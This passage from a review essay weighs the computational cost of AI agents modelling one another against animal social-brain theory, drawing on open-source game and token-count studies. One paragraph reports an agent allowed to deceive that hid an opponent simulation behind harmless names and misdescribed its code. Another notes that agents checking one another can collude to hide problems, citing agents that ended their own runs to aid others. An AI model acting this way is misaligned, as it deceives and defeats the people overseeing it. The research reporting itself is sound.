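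*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports a worse result for the reasoning models themselves. Groups of models played public goods games in which they could join an institution that sanctions its members. Models designed for reasoning contributed less, joined less often and ended with lower total payoffs than conventional models. The two kinds of model differ in more than how much they reason, and neither experiment isolates the effect of predicting partners' behaviour. Still, the two results count against assuming that an agent that thinks longer will do better when interacting with others.

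### Agents that read each other's code

An animal has to infer from a companion's behaviour what it will do, but a program can sometimes read its opponent's code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models understand such code. They asked the models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly for 88% of the programs after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and for 84% after they replaced all the names with meaningless strings.

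Models without built-in reasoning did better when the researchers asked them to reason first. Mistral Small's accuracy rose from 40% to 80%, but GPT-4.1's rose only from 78% to 85%. More capable models may therefore benefit less from extra reasoning, although GPT-4.1 also had less room to improve.

In the main experiment, agents running a model called Kimi-K2 wrote programs that played ten rounds against each other. Each agent then received its opponent's program and the results, and wrote a new program, for ten cycles in all. Some agents had instructions to maximise their score, others had to do so as cooperatively as possible, and a third group could use deception. They played the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which a player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but its opponent loses 2 if the coin is the opponent's colour.

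All three kinds of agent generally did best with cooperative partners. The deceptive agents exploited those partners moderately but did not substantially outscore their opponents overall. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report the payoffs only in a chart. More importantly, every agent could see its opponent's code, so the experiment does not measure how much agents gained from reading it.

The programs inspected each other's code most in the first cycle and much less later. The agents still responded to one another, since only 9.9% of later strategies had no clear link to the opponent's previous program. Kimi-K2 was already studying the opponent when it wrote each program, so it could make one prediction for all ten rounds, and the program itself could follow a simpler rule based on past moves.

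All the experiments cost less than $50 in fees for running the models. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not subtract these fees from the agents' payoffs. When they used the payoffs to simulate evolution, agents that simply maximised their score took over in the Coin Game, while in the prisoner's dilemma either the cooperative or the deceptive type could persist. Every type had its opponent's code, so the simulation cannot show whether code reading would survive if it lowered an agent's payoff.

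Readable code can still be misleading. One agent that had permission to deceive planned to simulate its opponent's next move, hide the simulation behind harmless names and describe it as a slightly improved simple rule. Its program also seems to simulate the opponent incorrectly, keeping the agent's own favourite coin as the target instead of switching to the opponent's. A careful reader can find such an error in a program, but researchers could only guess at a similar error in an ape from its choices.

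### Proofs, simulations and collusion

A program that reads its opponent's code can decide whether to cooperate based on what it finds. The simplest version, CliqueBot, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so even a trivial difference in the code prevents cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible program, DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two DupocBots meet, each one's decision depends on the other's, but Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that they cooperate if the permitted length is large enough.

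Another approach is to run the opponent's program and see what it does. If both programs do this, each simulation starts another. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that avoids an endless chain by cooperating without running a simulation with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulating its opponent and copying the result. If both players use this program, the chain eventually reaches a copy that cooperates without simulating, and each program in the chain copies that choice.

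With the helping payoffs used earlier, a program that always helps gets 2 from this partner. One that never helps gets 3 only when the partner does not look, so it averages 3ε. Helping is better if ε is below 2/3, which means the partner must look more than a third of the time. The same threshold applied to the probability that a conditional cooperator in a repeated game would meet its partner again. The thresholds match because games between such programs correspond to repeated games, as Caspar Oesterheld proved in 2019.

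Two of these programs run an average of (1 − ε)/ε simulations, which is 9 when ε is 0.1. With three players, each simulation involves two other players and so starts an average of 2 − 2ε new simulations, or 1.8 when ε is 0.1. At that rate, the tenth step of the chain alone averages about 357 simulations, and the expected total is infinite. The burden of modelling others can therefore grow much faster than the group, as the social brain hypothesis supposes. But this growth results from one way of programming the agents, and a rule without nested simulations would avoid it.

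Most deployed models are not fully transparent, so Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only a set of probabilities for what the opponent's program might be. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more revealing information increased both the cooperation that could persist in equilibrium and the cooperation that evolved under replicator dynamics. The payoffs came only from the game and included no penalty for searching through longer proofs.

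In Heller and Mohlin's game theory model, stable cooperation required players to see each other's preferences. Animals seemed unlikely to meet this condition, but programs that can inspect each other may come close.

However, people may not want this cooperation. Developers sometimes use one AI agent to check another, and the check fails if the two cooperate to hide a problem. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on an incident involving OpenAI agents and the company Hugging Face, in which some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others. Biologists usually ask whether cooperation benefits the animals that cooperate, but for AI agents it also matters whether the people who deployed them wanted it.

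### Counting tokens

The most complete token counts come from games that involve little modelling of others. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports that GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, averaged 7,248 tokens per move in tic-tac-toe and 15,518 when the same game was disguised as a story. Across the models tested, the quality of moves changed much less than the token counts, so the models probably used much of the extra reasoning to work out what the game was.

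Larger models did not always use more tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 used the fewest in the comparison, while GLM-5.2, also in the top tier, used among the most. A token from a large model usually takes more computation than one from a small model, so the models cannot be ranked by energy or money from these counts alone.

*SOM* (2026) measured how many tokens agents use in games when they model their opponents. Its method builds a diagram of what causes an opponent's choices. Rebuilding the diagram throughout the game took more tokens than any method it was compared with. Reusing a finished diagram took far fewer, about as many as methods that reason a set number of steps ahead.

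Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent uses 20,000 tokens to build a model of an opponent and 2,000 more for each prediction. A single prediction then takes 22,000 tokens, but twenty predictions average 3,000 each. This supports the idea that modelling is most useful with partners an agent meets repeatedly, provided they do not change so much that the old model predicts them poorly.

### Arms races in nature and in training

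Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, compared learning agents with Humphrey's account of intelligence. They imagined someone alone at a Go board, trying to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to place stones along the edge, and once the player finds it, there is nothing left to learn. With an opponent there is always more to learn, because each improvement by one player gives the other something new to overcome. Leibo and colleagues call this self-generated series of challenges an autocurriculum.

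Go programs are good evidence that an autocurriculum can work. AlphaZero reached a very high standard by playing against itself, without people designing ever harder problems for it. But an autocurriculum can also cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where players may keep changing strategy without improving. Leibo and colleagues note that successful training methods usually match an agent against many earlier versions as well as the latest, so that it does not forget how to beat them.

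Natural populations have no such archive. In the example of readers and defectors, readers become less common whenever defectors are rare. A developer could prevent this by keeping enough defectors in the training games, whether or not they would survive there unaided. Training can therefore preserve a social skill that would decline under natural selection. This argument is based on how the two processes work, and none of these experiments tested it.

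In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) extend the comparison to lasting relationships. They argue that AI progress depends increasingly on producing new data to learn from, and that social interaction can supply it. Reciprocity creates an opportunity to cheat, so agents benefit from detecting cheats and, as detection improves, from evading it. In their view, contests between two players with opposed interests eventually stop producing anything new, so agents also need partners they can cooperate with.

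They add that the energy needs of brains held back such races in our ancestors until language let people store knowledge outside individual brains. They also note that individuals often become simpler when a group is so closely integrated that it acts almost as one organism, as in insect colonies. The comparison is a plausible account of where hard problems come from, but it does not show that solving them is worth the computation. They offer it as a proposal for research.

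### Paying for capacity or for use

Most of the energy a human brain uses goes to maintaining its capacity to think, and hard thought adds only 5%. Reasoning adds far more to the computation a language model uses, and can account for most of it. If GPT-5 nano could have stated a tic-tac-toe move in ten tokens, its reasoning made the output more than 700 times as long. The ten tokens are a guess, unlike the measured length of the output, but no reasonable guess would bring the increase near 5%.

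Training a model is its capacity cost. If training costs *T*, the model makes *N* predictions before its developer retires it, and each prediction costs *k* to run, the average cost is

*T*/*N* + *k*.

A monkey's brain serves one monkey, so *N* cannot exceed the number of predictions it makes in its life. Many users can share a trained model, which makes *T*/*N* small. In the earlier example, brain tissue that helped an animal once a week had to bring in 210 kcal each time, whereas someone who consults a model once a week usually pays only for that week's use.

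Rare encounters are therefore a weaker argument against modelling for AI agents than for animals. Deciding whether to make each prediction matters more, because skipping one saves nearly all of *k*. A general model also suits the condition DiGiovanni and colleagues identified, in which one flexible strategy replaces separate responses to many different games, but the agent still needs computation each time it works out what to do.

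van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025), in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, warn AI researchers against assuming that every social interaction requires theory of mind. If a colleague in a hot office asks you to open the window, you may get up out of habit. You start to wonder about her reasons only when you notice that she is sitting closer to it than you are. They argue that people mostly follow such scripts and reason about one another when something does not fit.

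Van der Meulen and colleagues cite a program that learned from records of people playing Coloured Trails, a negotiation game, and did about as well as one that reasoned explicitly about its opponent. They also describe a cooperative counting task in which partners needed to think about each other to establish a strategy, but not to keep using it. Both examples strengthen the biological argument that simple rules can handle much of social life. Van der Meulen and colleagues say that theory of mind takes mental effort and leads people to make mistakes. The case for habit is stronger still for language models, since the tokens it saves are easy to count.

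### Who selects the agents, and for what

An animal passes on the traits of its brain only if it reproduces, and it must also supply the energy that brain uses. Developers choose which AI models to keep, training objectives shape what those models do, and users decide which ones to run. Any of these may favour a model for reasons unrelated to its success with other agents. An agent that spends $10 on computation to gain $5 in a negotiation might remain in service because a different department pays for the computation. The survival of a resource-intensive ability is therefore weaker evidence of its value in AI agents than in animals.

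The simulations by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner leave out this difference, because their agents multiply according to their game payoffs. The results show which types of agent would spread, assuming that developers copy whichever types score best.

Language models also learn about people as a by-product of learning to predict text. Stories, arguments and records of negotiations often show people anticipating one another, and a model that predicts the next word well must pick up some of these patterns. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that Kimi-K2's strategies may come partly from published work on the prisoner's dilemma. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note more broadly that today's most capable systems learned from data that human culture produced.

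A model's ability to predict others therefore need not have repaid a separate cost. The same difficulty arises with brain tissue that animals also need for foraging, but it is greater for language models because developers train them on text for many purposes at once. Van der Meulen and colleagues also caution that passing theory-of-mind tests does not show that a model can use theory of mind in other settings. Showing that social demands produced the ability would require comparing the results of training with and without those demands.

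In *ToM4AI 2026*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) ask whether the benefits of theory of mind can be separated from the conditions that produced it in people. Human reasoning about others developed under the threat of losing one's reputation, being expelled from a group or dying. AI agents don't face these threats in the same way. The editors leave the question open, but suggest that human biases may have advantages, such as reducing the computation needed to predict someone.

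Shared genes give siblings a common interest, but shared code does not necessarily give AI agents one. Two copies of the same model may work for customers with opposed interests. Each copy should be able to predict the other more easily, but their shared code is no reason for either to give away its customer's money. Identical code can be a disadvantage when two agents would do best by acting differently, as happened when the adaptive agents met their own copies.

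Similarity between programs can also make cooperation easier if the programs look for it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had the model DeepSeek-V3 write pairs of programs, without coordination between the two, that were each meant to cooperate with programs like themselves. Once both had cooperated in a round, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. Unlike siblings, these programs could base cooperation on similarity even though their interests still conflicted.

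### What cheaper reasoning would change

The energy needed to run a gram of brain tissue changes little within an animal's lifetime, but the price of computation can change from one model to the next. The 7,248 tokens that GPT-5 nano used for one move would cost about 7 cents at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, and 0.7 cents at $1 per million. A prediction that improves one decision in a hundred by $2 is worth 2 cents on average, so spending that many tokens on it would lose money at the first price and make money at the second. A finding about whether prediction is worth its price may therefore soon be out of date.

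Reducing the payoff deduction for reasoning does not always leave agents better off, because their opponents can also reason further. In Heller and Mohlin's version of rock-paper-scissors, the average payoff was −0.8 when the deduction for each level was 0.8 more than for the one below. If the deduction rises by only 0.4 per level, the same calculation gives five levels with 20% of players at each. The average player then reasons twice as many levels above the lowest, with half the deduction for each, so the average payoff is still −0.8.

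Reducing the computation that reasoning requires is more valuable where better predictions create new gains to share. In Mu and colleagues' game, two agents that coordinate both earn points they would not otherwise have had. If finding a partner's level took less computation, both agents could keep the saving.
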